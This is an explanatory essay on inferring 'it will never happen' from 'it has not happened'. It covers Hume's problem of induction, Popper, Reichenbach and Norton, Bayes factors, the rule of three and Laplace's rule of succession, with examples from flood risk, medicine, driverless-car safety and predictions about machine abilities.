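# Inductive reasoning and the argument that what has not happened will never happen

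## The argument and the terms needed to assess it

The argument from non-occurrence is the inference from "it has not happened" to "it will not happen". Philosophers class it as inductive reasoning, which means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People apply it to wars, illnesses, natural disasters and machines, as when someone argues that no computer will do a certain job because none has done it so far. The conclusion may cover a short period ("not next year") or all of the future ("never"), and a record that strongly supports the short-term conclusion can provide almost no support for "never".

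Suppose the owners of a house by a river have lived there for fifty years, the water has never reached the door, and they conclude that they do not need flood insurance. This reasoning is common enough that official agencies warn against it. FloodSmart's *Flood Risk is Unpredictable and Always Changing*, a page of advice to insurance agents from the US flood insurance programme, describes clients who believe they are immune to future floods because there have been none in the past. FEMA, the US disaster agency, tells households not to make the same assumption about their area.

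Even people who have been through a flood gradually come to accept this argument. Robert Kates, a scholar of natural hazards, interviewed residents of LaFollette, Tennessee, for his 1962 dissertation. As Travis recounts in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, several business owners had stocked sandbags right after a flood, then gradually got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interviews were not sure where the bags were. Some of this was probably forgetting rather than inference, but the effect on their preparations was the same.

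### Three conclusions from one record

From their fifty dry years the owners could draw any of these:

1. The river will not flood the house next year.
2. The river will not flood the house in the next thirty years.
3. The river will never flood the house.

"Never" entails "not in thirty years", which entails "not next year", but neither entailment holds in reverse. Floods show how much the three conclusions can differ in probability. Hydrologists use the name "100-year flood" for a flood with a 1% chance of occurring, at that size or larger, in any one year. The US Geological Survey (USGS) calculates in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a home in the zone such a flood would cover has a 26% chance of being flooded at least once during a thirty-year mortgage. For that home, "no flood next year" therefore has a 99% chance of being right, and "no flood in thirty years" has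 a 74% chance. If the river goes on behaving the same way, "there will never be a flood" is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of five hundred years without one is below 1%.

The owners could have learned little from fifty dry years about whether they lived in such a zone. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 60% chance of staying dry for fifty years, so even in the zone a dry half-century is more likely than not. Floods also come irregularly. In a 98-year record of the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found gaps of 4 to 28 years between "10-year floods".

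Philosophers have long distinguished inferences about the next case from inferences about all cases. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the standard form of the first: all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B. This is enumerative induction, in which the only evidence is that the observed cases agree. If A is "year" and B is "dry", this is the owners' argument in its weakest form. To reach "never", they have to replace "the next instance" with "every instance", which makes the conclusion a universal generalization, a claim about every case.

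Evidence can make a generalisation more probable without making the next case more likely to fit it. Broad (1928) calculated both probabilities for a bag of coloured counters in *The Principles of Problematic Induction*. Suppose the bag holds ten counters, each independently red or white with equal chance, and someone draws nine and finds them all red. By Broad's formulas, the tenth is still as likely to be white as red, because on these assumptions the colour of one counter carries no information about another. Yet the probability that all ten are red has risen from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, only because nine of the ten counters that could have been white have turned out to be red.

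A claim about a fixed period becomes more probable in the same way, as the period passes without a counterexample. If no flood has occurred by 2026, the claim "No flood between 1976 and 2056" is more likely to be true than it was in 1976, if only because fifty of the eighty years are over. The claim that there will never be a flood does not become more probable in this way, because the number of years still to come never shrinks.

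### Improbable and impossible

In a valid deductive argument, by contrast, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. If the river cannot rise more than twenty feet, and the doorstep stands thirty feet above it, then the river cannot reach the doorstep. Another fifty years of watching might cast doubt on the twenty-foot limit, but it would not strengthen the reasoning. Induction does not guarantee its conclusions in this way. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as drawing the "best" conclusions from observations that are almost always incomplete, which rules out certainty. Russell (1912), in *On Induction*, held that even for the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, the most anyone can ask for is a reason to think it likely.

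So the dry years can make a flood improbable but not impossible. If the chance of a flood stays at one in ten thousand a year, the chance of at least one flood in ten thousand years is about 63%. As long as the yearly chance doesn't shrink, a flood becomes almost certain over a long enough period.

"It will never happen" is also a different claim from "it cannot happen". Suppose the town keeps improving its defences so that the chance of a flood halves every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. Over all future years these chances add up to 2%, so the house has at least a 98% chance of never flooding, although a flood remains possible every year. Someone can therefore believe "never" without believing "impossible", but only with some reason to think that the chance is falling fast, and fifty dry years alone are not enough reason to think so.

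### What one occurrence settles and what waiting settles

The logical form of "never" creates a further difficulty. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) distinguishes universal statements from existential ones. "There is no perpetual motion machine", which he offers as a way of putting the law of conservation of energy, is universal, and "There are white ravens" is existential. The negation of either kind is a statement of the other kind. Both kinds, in their strict form, apply to all places and times, which nobody can search in full. Finding one white raven proves the existential claim and refutes the universal claim that no raven is white. Failing to find one, however long the search, neither proves the universal claim nor refutes the existential one.

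A single occurrence would refute "it will never happen" and confirm "it will happen some day", but however long the event fails to occur, neither claim is settled, because it could still happen later. Adding a deadline to both claims makes it possible to settle them, because there is then a limited period to check.

| Claim | If the event occurs | If people wait and it does not occur |
|---|---|---|
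| It will never happen | False | Still open, however long they wait |
| It will happen some day | True | Still open, however long they wait |
| It will not happen before 2056 | False, if it occurs before 2056 | True once 2056 arrives |
| It will happen before 2056 | True, if it occurs before 2056 | False once 2056 arrives |

Popper's strict statements mention no particular thing, so a claim about "this house" does not match them exactly. Once the house is gone, "this house never flooded" becomes an ordinary historical claim that a good enough record could confirm. There is no similar point at which a record could settle a claim about what machines will ever do.

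In logic, a single counter-instance can refute a general claim, but in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, observers make errors and have to decide whether an apparent counter-instance is real. Water in the cellar, for example, may have come from a burst pipe. Even a claim that specifies a date cannot settle the dispute unless the two sides have agreed beforehand on what counts as a flood.

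In a dispute about whether machines will ever do some task, only a machine doing the task can refute the sceptics' "never", and no number of failures can refute the enthusiasts' "some day". If an enthusiast names a year and it passes without a machine doing the task, the dated prediction is refuted but "some day" is not, and the enthusiast can name another year.

The two positions are not quite equal. One success would refute the sceptics' claim, which makes it empirical on Popper's criterion, whereas he classed a "there is" statement with nothing else attached as metaphysical. This counts in favour of the sceptics' claim as a hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

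A date or a theory can make a prediction about "some day" testable. Popper's example is hafnium, the chemical element with atomic number 72. Chemists could not test the bare statement that such an element existed, and their searches failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Enthusiasts similarly give their critics something to check when they explain what has to happen first and how anyone could tell whether it is happening.

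### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Most evidence makes a claim more or less probable without proving or refuting it. Measuring that change requires a few terms. A trial is one occasion on which the event could have happened. For the house, each year can count as a trial. A base rate is how common something is in a group of comparable cases, such as the share of houses along this river that stand in the flood zone. The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. A base rate often makes a good prior, as when a doctor starts from the prevalence of a disease before looking at a patient's test result.

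Bayes' theorem connects the prior to the posterior. Its simplest version uses odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the rival is. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this ratio the likelihood ratio and shows that the two quantities are equal.)

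Suppose that one in five houses on this stretch of river is beyond the water's reach, the rest are in the 1% zone, and the owners do not know which kind they have. The prior odds on "beyond reach" are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A house beyond reach was certain to stay dry for fifty years, while a house in the zone had a chance of about 0.605. The Bayes factor for the fifty dry years is therefore 1 divided by 0.605, or about 1.65. The posterior odds are 1.65 to 4, a probability of roughly 29%.

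Half a century without a flood has raised the owners' confidence that they will never have one from 20% to 29%. On these figures, they can be more than 99% confident that next year will be dry and about 82% confident that the next thirty years will be. Their confidence in "never" should still be only 29%, because a house in the zone will eventually flood if the 1% annual chance persists.

The result is very different if the rival hypothesis is that the river floods such houses one year in ten. The chance of fifty dry years would then be about 0.5%, the Bayes factor would be about 194, and the same prior odds would give the owners a 98% probability that their house lies beyond the river's reach. A long period without an event is much stronger evidence against the event being frequent than against its being rare.

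A bare claim that something will happen "some day" is hard to argue with because it assigns no probability to fifty years without the event, or to five hundred, so there is no Bayes factor to calculate. Once its defenders commit to a rate, even a rough one, every uneventful year counts against their claim by a definite amount. Evidence cannot move people on either side who start out certain, because they give the opposing view prior odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any finite Bayes factor is still zero.

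### What the argument assumes

The owners' inference depends on four assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first is that there have been enough trials. How many are enough depends on how rare the event would be if it were possible, as the two Bayes factors show. Counting days instead of years does not strengthen the owners' argument. It gives them more than 18,000 trials from the same fifty years, but the chance of a flood on each is correspondingly smaller.

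They also assume that future years will be like past ones. Broad argued that every inductive argument presupposes a cause that either stays constant through all the trials or changes in ways the reasoner knows at every stage. Rivers do not always meet this condition. FEMA says that drought and urban development change the ground's surface and therefore the risk, and USGS also lists new dams and reservoirs and long-term shifts in climate. David Hume raised the more general doubt that no argument can show that the future will resemble the past without already assuming that it will.

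A third assumption is that the record would show a flood if there had been one. The owners can vouch for their own fifty years. Before that, they rely on what earlier occupants chose to mention, and they cannot ask the occupants of any house that the river swept away.

The last concerns only those who conclude that the house will never flood. They need a reason to extend a finite run of dry years to all future years, and more dry years of the same kind do not provide one. A survey showing that the house stands well above any level the river could physically reach might, and it would serve equally well for owners who had moved in last week.

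## Hume's problem of induction and the main replies

The owners of the riverside house assumed that future years would be like past ones. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has to assume that the future will be like the past, and he found none. He repeated the argument more briefly in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Karl Popper and Hans Reichenbach both thought the argument unanswerable and looked for ways to defend science while accepting it.

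### The argument

Hume's main example is bread. Someone who has often eaten bread has found that it nourishes, and expects the next loaf to do the same. Hume pointed out that "bread has nourished me" and "the next loaf will nourish me" are different claims, and he asked for the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Henderson reconstructs his argument premise by premise. Slightly condensed, it runs:

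1. To infer future cases from past ones, people have to suppose that the cases they have not observed resemble the ones they have. Philosophers call this the uniformity principle.
2. Any argument for the principle must be either demonstrative, which means that it uses pure reasoning as mathematics does, or probable, which means that it draws on experience.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. People can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument establishes it.
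4. Every probable argument presupposes the uniformity principle, so a probable argument for the principle would be circular.
5. There is therefore no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning from past cases to future ones.
6. An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is unjustified, so inferences from past to future are unjustified.

To support step 3, Hume asked his readers to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Nothing like this has ever happened, but the description makes sense, and pure reasoning cannot rule out what makes sense. For the same reason, it cannot rule out the claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

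Most people's first reply to Hume is that induction has worked so far. But concluding that it will keep working is another induction, which is the circle in step 4. Some philosophers think this kind of circle is harmless. One of them, David Papineau, concedes that the argument was never "supposed to do very much" beyond checking that our beliefs are consistent. It cannot persuade a doubter because, as Henderson explains, people with absurd habits of inference can defend themselves in the same way. For example, someone who always expects observed patterns to break could argue that this policy will succeed from now on because it has nearly always failed.

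Another reply is that bread nourishes because of what it is made of, and the next loaf will be made of the same things. Hume answered that experience shows only that the loaves we ate had the power to nourish at the time. That similar-looking loaves will have it tomorrow is a further inference from past to future. If someone supports that inference with more experience, Hume can ask the same question again, without end.

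### What Hume did and did not conclude

Hume questioned the foundation of induction without telling anyone to stop using it. In the *Enquiry* he wrote that only a "fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and that he was quite satisfied with it as an agent but wanted, as a philosopher, to learn its foundation. He explained induction by custom, or habit. After seeing flame and heat together many times, people cannot help expecting heat when they see flame. Hume thought this explained why people draw from a thousand cases a conclusion that they would not draw from one, although the thousandth is no different from the first. In geometry, by contrast, a person who reasons correctly about one circle learns as much as they would from inspecting every circle.

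In other places he sounds much more sceptical. In *Of the probability of causes*, another section of the *Treatise*, he wrote that even after seeing two things constantly together "we have no reason to draw any inference" about cases beyond our experience. Scholars still disagree about how sceptical he meant to be. Henderson reports that Don Garrett and David Owen take him to have been doing psychology. On their reading, he showed that reasoning does not produce these inferences, but left open whether they are justified and never asserted step 6. Most readers since the eighteenth century have taken him to be a sceptic about induction.

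On either reading, Hume still treated some inductions as better than others. He wrote that if nineteen of every twenty ships have returned, he expects nineteen of the next twenty to return, and he is less confident about any one of them than he would be if no ship had ever been lost. He also gave rules for judging causes.

Hume had looked for an argument that would justify induction and had not found one. Concluding that none exists would itself have been an argument from non-occurrence, and Hume called it "unpardonable arrogance" for a man to draw that conclusion from his own failure. Even if all the learned had searched for several ages without success, he wrote, it might still be rash to declare a subject beyond human comprehension. He therefore divided all possible arguments into two kinds and tried to show that neither could justify induction. If he was right, his conclusion also covers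 arguments that nobody has thought of yet. He admitted that a division like this might be incomplete.

### Doing without induction

Popper called the difficulties of inductive logic "insurmountable" and denied that science needs such a logic. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1934) calls his own view deductivism. On this view, scientists propose a hypothesis, however they arrived at it, and only then test it. A false prediction refutes the hypothesis by ordinary deduction, which Hume did not dispute.

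A drawback of Popper's view is that a successful prediction gives no support to the hypothesis. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he rejected the widespread belief that induction can help us assess how probable a hypothesis is. If he was right, fifty dry years gave the owners of the house no reason to expect a fifty-first. They could say only that the years had not refuted "this house will never flood".

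Wesley Salmon objected, as Henderson explains, that at any time many hypotheses are unrefuted, and they contradict each other. "No machine will ever do this job", "a machine will first do it in 2040" and "a machine will first do it in 2050" have all survived every test so far. A student deciding whether to train for the job needs to know which of them to rely on, and she cannot deduce that from the record. Popper ranked hypotheses by "corroboration", roughly how well they have stood up to severe tests. But corroboration is no guide to next year if it only summarises past tests, and using it as a guide looks like induction under another name. It would not help this student anyway, since the three hypotheses have faced the same tests with the same results.

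### Betting on induction

Reichenbach looked for a weaker kind of justification. He compared a person who makes inductions to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that if anything can, an operation can.

His rule was to bet that if an event has happened in *m* out of *n* trials, its long-run frequency is close to *m*/*n*, and to revise the bet as more trials come in. If the frequency eventually settles towards a limit, anyone who keeps following the rule will end up as close to that limit as they like, however badly they did at the start. If it does not, there is no limit for any method to find. He avoided Hume's objection by never claiming that the next bet would probably succeed.

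The same guarantee covers countless other rules, as Henderson points out and Reichenbach himself recognised. One such rule is "for the first million trials, bet that the event happens every time; after that, bet on *m*/*n*", which reaches the same limit. So the guarantee gives no reason to prefer Reichenbach's rule to this one for any prediction that a living person needs to make. Reichenbach replied that his rule was easier to handle and carried the smallest risk. But ease of handling is not evidence of truth, and the risk of a bet depends on what is at stake. Marc Lange objects that the argument presumes there is "no cost to trying". The owners of the house could lose a great deal if they bet on a flood frequency of zero and cancel their insurance.

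Even if Reichenbach's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that an event that hasn't happened never will. After any number of trials without the event, his rule is to bet that its long-run frequency is zero, but an event with a long-run frequency of zero can still happen infinitely often. One example is an event that happens only in years 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

Machines raise a different difficulty, because once one machine can do a task, others usually can too. Suppose that machines fail a yearly test for a hundred years and then pass it every year. Reichenbach's rule puts the frequency of passes at 0% throughout the first century and 50% at the end of the second, after which the estimate gradually approaches 100%. The rule fully meets his standard, even though anyone who took its 0% to mean "never" was wrong throughout the first century.

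### Local facts in place of a general rule

John Norton, a philosopher of science, disputes the first step of Hume's argument, which assumes that all inductions rest on one very general principle. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that "all induction is local", meaning that each induction rests on particular facts about its own subject. On this view, Hume may have made a logical error by inferring, from the fact that every induction presupposes something, that all inductions presuppose the same thing. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that everyone has the same mother.

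One of Norton's cases is the chemist Marie Curie, who had only specks of radium chloride and inferred from them the crystalline form of all radium chloride. This was a good inference, because nineteenth-century chemists had established that a crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Her samples were also all tiny, and it would have been a terrible inference that all samples of radium chloride are tiny. Both inferences have the pattern "these samples are B, so all samples are B", and both use the same samples. They differ because there is a background fact about crystal forms and no such fact about sample sizes. Henderson has an everyday example: a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. (Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is a more elaborate case of the same trouble.)

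Chemists learned the background facts about crystals from earlier inductions, which relied on other facts, which people learned from still earlier inductions. Norton has therefore replaced Hume's circle with a regress, which he thinks ends harmlessly. Samir Okasha suggests, more cautiously, that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, while Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn think that it still leads to scepticism. Norton's theory is therefore at best an unfinished answer to Hume. Even if the regress is a problem, the theory is probably the most useful of these replies for explaining how people tell good inductions from bad ones.

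It also shows what a sceptic about machines must establish. "No machine has done this" is a fact about the machines built so far. To conclude that "no machine ever will", the sceptic needs a further fact that covers all the machines people could build, as the chemists' fact about crystals covered all radium chloride. Norton gives a similar example of an induction that can go wrong. If past winters in some place have all been snowy, it is reasonable to expect snow next winter if the climate is stable, but not if the world is warming. Machines change too, because engineers change them on purpose. For "not next year", the sceptic may need only a modest fact, such as that nobody is close to a working design.

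### Learning theory and the no-free-lunch result

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well algorithms can learn from data. Its best-known contribution to this debate is the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. In the simplest case, each trial has two possible results, event or no event, and every possible sequence of results is equally probable. Suppose fifty trials have gone by without the event. Exactly half of the sequences that begin this way have the event on trial 51, so its chance is one in two. The chance would be the same after fifty occurrences. Henderson notes that, on these assumptions, any learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half, no better than guessing. Broad's bag of independent red and white counters behaved in the same way.

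Nobody can learn from experience without first treating some sequences of outcomes as more probable than others, a preference computer scientists call an inductive bias. For example, the next ten trials can turn out in 1,024 ways, and the event is absent from only one of them. This doesn't refute the prediction that the event will never happen, because the count matters only if every sequence is equally probable. On that assumption, the sun would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of rising on all of the next ten mornings, however often it had risen before.

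The philosopher Roger White tried to show that the preference needs no evidence. He argued that induction fails only if the world is arranged in some very specific way, and that such arrangements make up a small fraction of all possibilities. Schurz replied by citing Wolpert's result that induction has no such advantage if every sequence counts equally.

Other learning theorists accept the need for assumptions and ask what can be guaranteed given them. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald distinguish algorithms that use only data from those that also use a model, meaning a set of hypotheses chosen in advance. Mathematicians have proved general guarantees for the second kind. For instance, under suitable conditions, a reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem will converge on the truth, relative to the prior probabilities they started with. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and defend a single prior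 for all problems, based on work that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This prior favours simple hypotheses without excluding complicated ones. They write that, with it, one can argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference "is solved".

These guarantees assume that the world fits the model, or that it is simple, which is the kind of assumption Hume asked people to justify. The difficulty is especially clear with "never". The hypotheses "no machine will ever do this" and "no machine will do this before 2040, and then one will" predict the same observations until 2040, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 and no run of failures before then can favour either. Someone who prefers "never" because it is simpler may be reasonable, but the preference comes from their prior, not from the record.

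Schurz has tried to do better by developing Reichenbach's idea of a method that does as well as any other. He applies induction to methods of prediction rather than to events. His "meta-inductivist" predicts a weighted average of the available methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods that have done better so far. Using results from machine learning, he shows that in the long run this strategy does as well as the best method in a finite pool, whether or not nature is uniform. Ordinary induction has so far beaten its rivals, so the meta-inductivist relies on it.

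Sterkenburg objects that Schurz's argument justifies relying on ordinary induction for the next prediction at most, and only if induction has a large enough lead over rival methods. If another method began to do better, the meta-inductivist would switch. Schurz may therefore have shown why it is reasonable to say "not next time", and to say it again each time as long as it keeps working. His argument doesn't cover "never", which is a prediction made today about all future times.

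### The same doubt about every prediction

The claims that the sun will rise tomorrow, that machines will never do a given task, and that AI progress will continue all go beyond what anyone has observed. Each could conceivably be false, and anyone who defends one by pointing to the past assumes that the future will be like the past. If Hume's argument shows that one of these claims is unjustified, it shows the same of the other two.

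Hume's problem applies to both sides in arguments about AI, though each is tempted to use it only against the other. An enthusiast who tells a sceptic that past failures prove nothing about the future is right in Hume's sense, but the same is true of past progress. A sceptic who dismisses a rising trend because "nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past" also dismisses their own best evidence, the record of what machines have failed to do. To criticise one of these predictions in particular, a person has to find a fault that the other lacks. For example, the progress may have depended on something that is running out, or the failures may all have come from machines quite unlike those now in development.

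P. F. Strawson argued that we can answer whether a particular induction is justified, even if we can't answer whether induction in general is. In the analogy that Henderson quotes, people can look up whether an act is legal, but it makes no sense to ask whether the whole legal system is legal. For Strawson, being reasonable just means matching belief to evidence, and the evidence for a generalisation is stronger when there are more favourable cases from more varied circumstances. Laurence BonJour objects that meeting our usual standards does not show that a conclusion is likely to be true. This seems right as a reply to Strawson, but it applies equally to every induction, so it gives no reason to think one is worse than another.

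The sunrise helps show why inductions about "never" are especially weak. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is about as well supported as an inductive conclusion can be, because the record is enormous, the claim adds only one case to it, and astronomers know what makes the sun appear to rise. "The sun will rise every morning forever" rests on the same record, but astronomers expect it to be false because the sun will eventually run out of fuel.

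## What a run of non-occurrences supports, from the next trial to "never"

Hume asked what justifies assuming that future trials will be like past ones. Anyone who makes that assumption can calculate how strongly a record supports a prediction about the next trial, the next thousand, or all future trials. Suppose an event has not happened in 70 trials, its chance, *p*, is unknown but the same on every trial, and no trial affects another.

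### The rule of three

An event with a 1% chance per trial would be absent from 70 trials about half the time, so it would be rash to conclude from 0 occurrences in 70 trials that *p* is zero. It is more useful to ask how large *p* could be before such a run would be surprising.

The chance that one trial passes without the event is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* trials do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often count a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, so they solve

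(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. For 70 trials, the rule gives 4.3% and the exact equation gives 4.2%.

Statisticians call this figure the upper 95% confidence limit. The 95% describes the method, which gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever *p* really is. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below 4.2%, because that chance also depends on how plausible the different values of *p* were to begin with.

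James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of its examples, about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients reacted. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the standard agent. Even with the standard agent, there is about a 78% chance that none of 167 patients would have a serious reaction, so the report is hardly evidence that the new agent is safer.

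Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered the rule as a reminder to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. In shorter series it overestimates the limit, giving 30% for 10 patients when the exact figure is 26%.

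The limit is a worst case, so people who want a best estimate need a different formula. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*), which is about 0.6% for 70 trials. In one of their examples, a hospital changes how it manages sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients, while the national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three gives a limit of 6%, too high to show any improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a reduction in risk. This seems too generous to the hospital, since at the national rate it would still have seen no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time.

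Confusing a limit with an estimate can have serious consequences. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected only about 1 baby in 250,000, so her parents needed to know how often the test gave false alarms. If they had taken the rate to be zero because no false alarm had yet occurred, they would have concluded that she certainly had the disorder. Using the rule-of-three limit as the rate gave only about a 2% chance that she had it. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with medical experts' knowledge of the test to estimate the rate at 1 in 14,000, which gave about a 5% chance.

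### How far driverless cars would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same equation to driverless cars. They asked how many miles the cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, 3/*n* must fall to 1.09 in 100 million, so *n* must be about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

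By then, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. Human drivers would cover that distance without a death more than 98% of the time, so the record provided almost no evidence about the cars' fatality rate.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because they assume a perfect record. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to support the equivalent claim about injuries.

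Google's project later became Waymo. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported that its cars had passed one million miles with no human behind the wheel that January. Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in RAND's calculation.

That distance would pass RAND's test only if nobody had died in it. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, and reports 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. This is a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own figures and combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show that the cars have reached RAND's target for deaths. But they are much better evidence about serious crashes as a whole than a short clean record would be, because human drivers would have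 had enough of these crashes for the difference to show.

### Laplace's rule for the next trial

The rule of three limits *p* but does not give a probability for the next trial. To get one, a person has to decide how plausible each value of *p* was before the trials began. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption statisticians call a uniform prior.

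A thought experiment gives his answer without calculus. Imagine that a computer picks *p* at random between 0 and 1, then picks another random number for each trial, and that the event happens whenever the trial's number is lower than *p*. If 70 trials have passed without the event, *p* must be the lowest of the 71 numbers picked. The event will happen on the next trial only if the new number is lower still, which would make it the lowest of 72. The new number is equally likely to take any of the 72 places in the ranking, so the chance of this is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

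After *n* trials without the event, the same reasoning gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen on the next one. This is the rule of succession. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. According to Ristad's *A Natural Law of Succession* (1995), Laplace took history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, on all of which the sun had risen. The rule then gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it will not rise tomorrow. Ristad notes that this is more than five times the chance of winning a New Jersey lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 46.

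Laplace did not believe the figure either. He added at once that the sunrise was far more certain to anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. His rule is for people who know nothing about an event except how often it has happened. Hardly anyone knows so little about the sun, and no one knows so little about what machines can do, since people know something about how machines work and what engineers are trying to build.

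Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote Richard Price's different view of the first trial. Price published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1763 and added an appendix. He held that the first experiment on an unfamiliar object "would only inform us of one event that may follow", and gives no reason to expect the same again. In his view only repetition gives such a reason, so counting should begin with the second trial. After 70 trials this only changes 1/72 to 1/71, but it matters a great deal for someone who has seen a machine fail once and predicts that it will fail again.

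### Longer horizons

The thought experiment also covers longer periods. The next *m* trials will all be free of the event if *p* is still the lowest number after the computer has picked *m* more. The chance that *p* is the lowest of *n* + 1 numbers is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance that it is the lowest of *n* + *m* + 1 is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the smaller chance by the larger gives the chance that a clean record of *n* trials will continue for another *m*:

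(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

On a uniform prior, after 70 trials without the event, the chance that the next 10 will also be free of it is 71/81, or about 88%. The chance is exactly one half for the next 71 trials, about 9% for the next 700, and about 1% for the next 7,000. It falls to zero as the number of future trials grows without limit. Someone who starts from this prior and is now 98.6% sure that the event will not happen on the next trial should therefore give zero probability to its never happening.

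Treating 1/72 as the known chance of the event on every future trial would wrongly put the chance of another 700 clean trials at about 0.006% instead of 9%. The figures differ because 1/72 is an average over many possible values of *p*. If the clean run continues, the low values become more plausible, and the estimated chance of the event falls below 1/72.

The English logician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, saw the consequence in 1847. He calculated that if someone has examined 100 cases and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases being like the first 100. He wrote that no induction, however extensive, can by itself make a universal conclusion very probable if the cases still to come greatly outnumber those already examined.

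Broad derived the same result for a finite collection in 1918. He assumed that every possible number of red counters was equally likely, whereas in the bag of ten described earlier each counter was independently red or white. If someone has drawn *n* counters from a bag of *N* and all are red, the probability that the whole bag is red is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). For nine counters out of ten it is 10 in 11, and for 70 counters out of 770 it is about 9%. The probability is high only when most of the counters have been drawn. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, objects that scientists do not reason like this, since they are confident that ravens are black after seeing only a tiny fraction of them.

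The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained in 1939 that the low confidence Laplace's rule gives to such predictions "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". De Morgan had also found the result "at variance with all our notions", but he didn't think it was wrong. He argued that people don't form their notions by counting alone. They already believe, from long experience of other things, that nature follows regular laws, so one instance of a new phenomenon can persuade them as much as many would without that belief. He treated the probabilities from pure counting as minimums, which other knowledge could raise.

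The zero comes from the uniform prior, not from the 70 trials. If *p* is above zero, the event will almost certainly happen eventually, so "never" requires *p* to be exactly zero. A uniform prior spreads its probability over infinitely many values of *p* and gives no single value any. The hypothesis that *p* is exactly zero therefore starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

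One way out is to give up "never" and claim only that *p* is small. With a uniform prior, 70 trials without the event make it about 97% probable that *p* is below 5%, but only about 51% probable that it is below 1% and about 7% probable that it is below 0.1%. Hutter considers this approach "not unreasonable" but unattractive. It may be enough for people who only want to know how common an event is, but it does not help someone who wants to say that the event will never happen.

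### Giving "never" a prior probability

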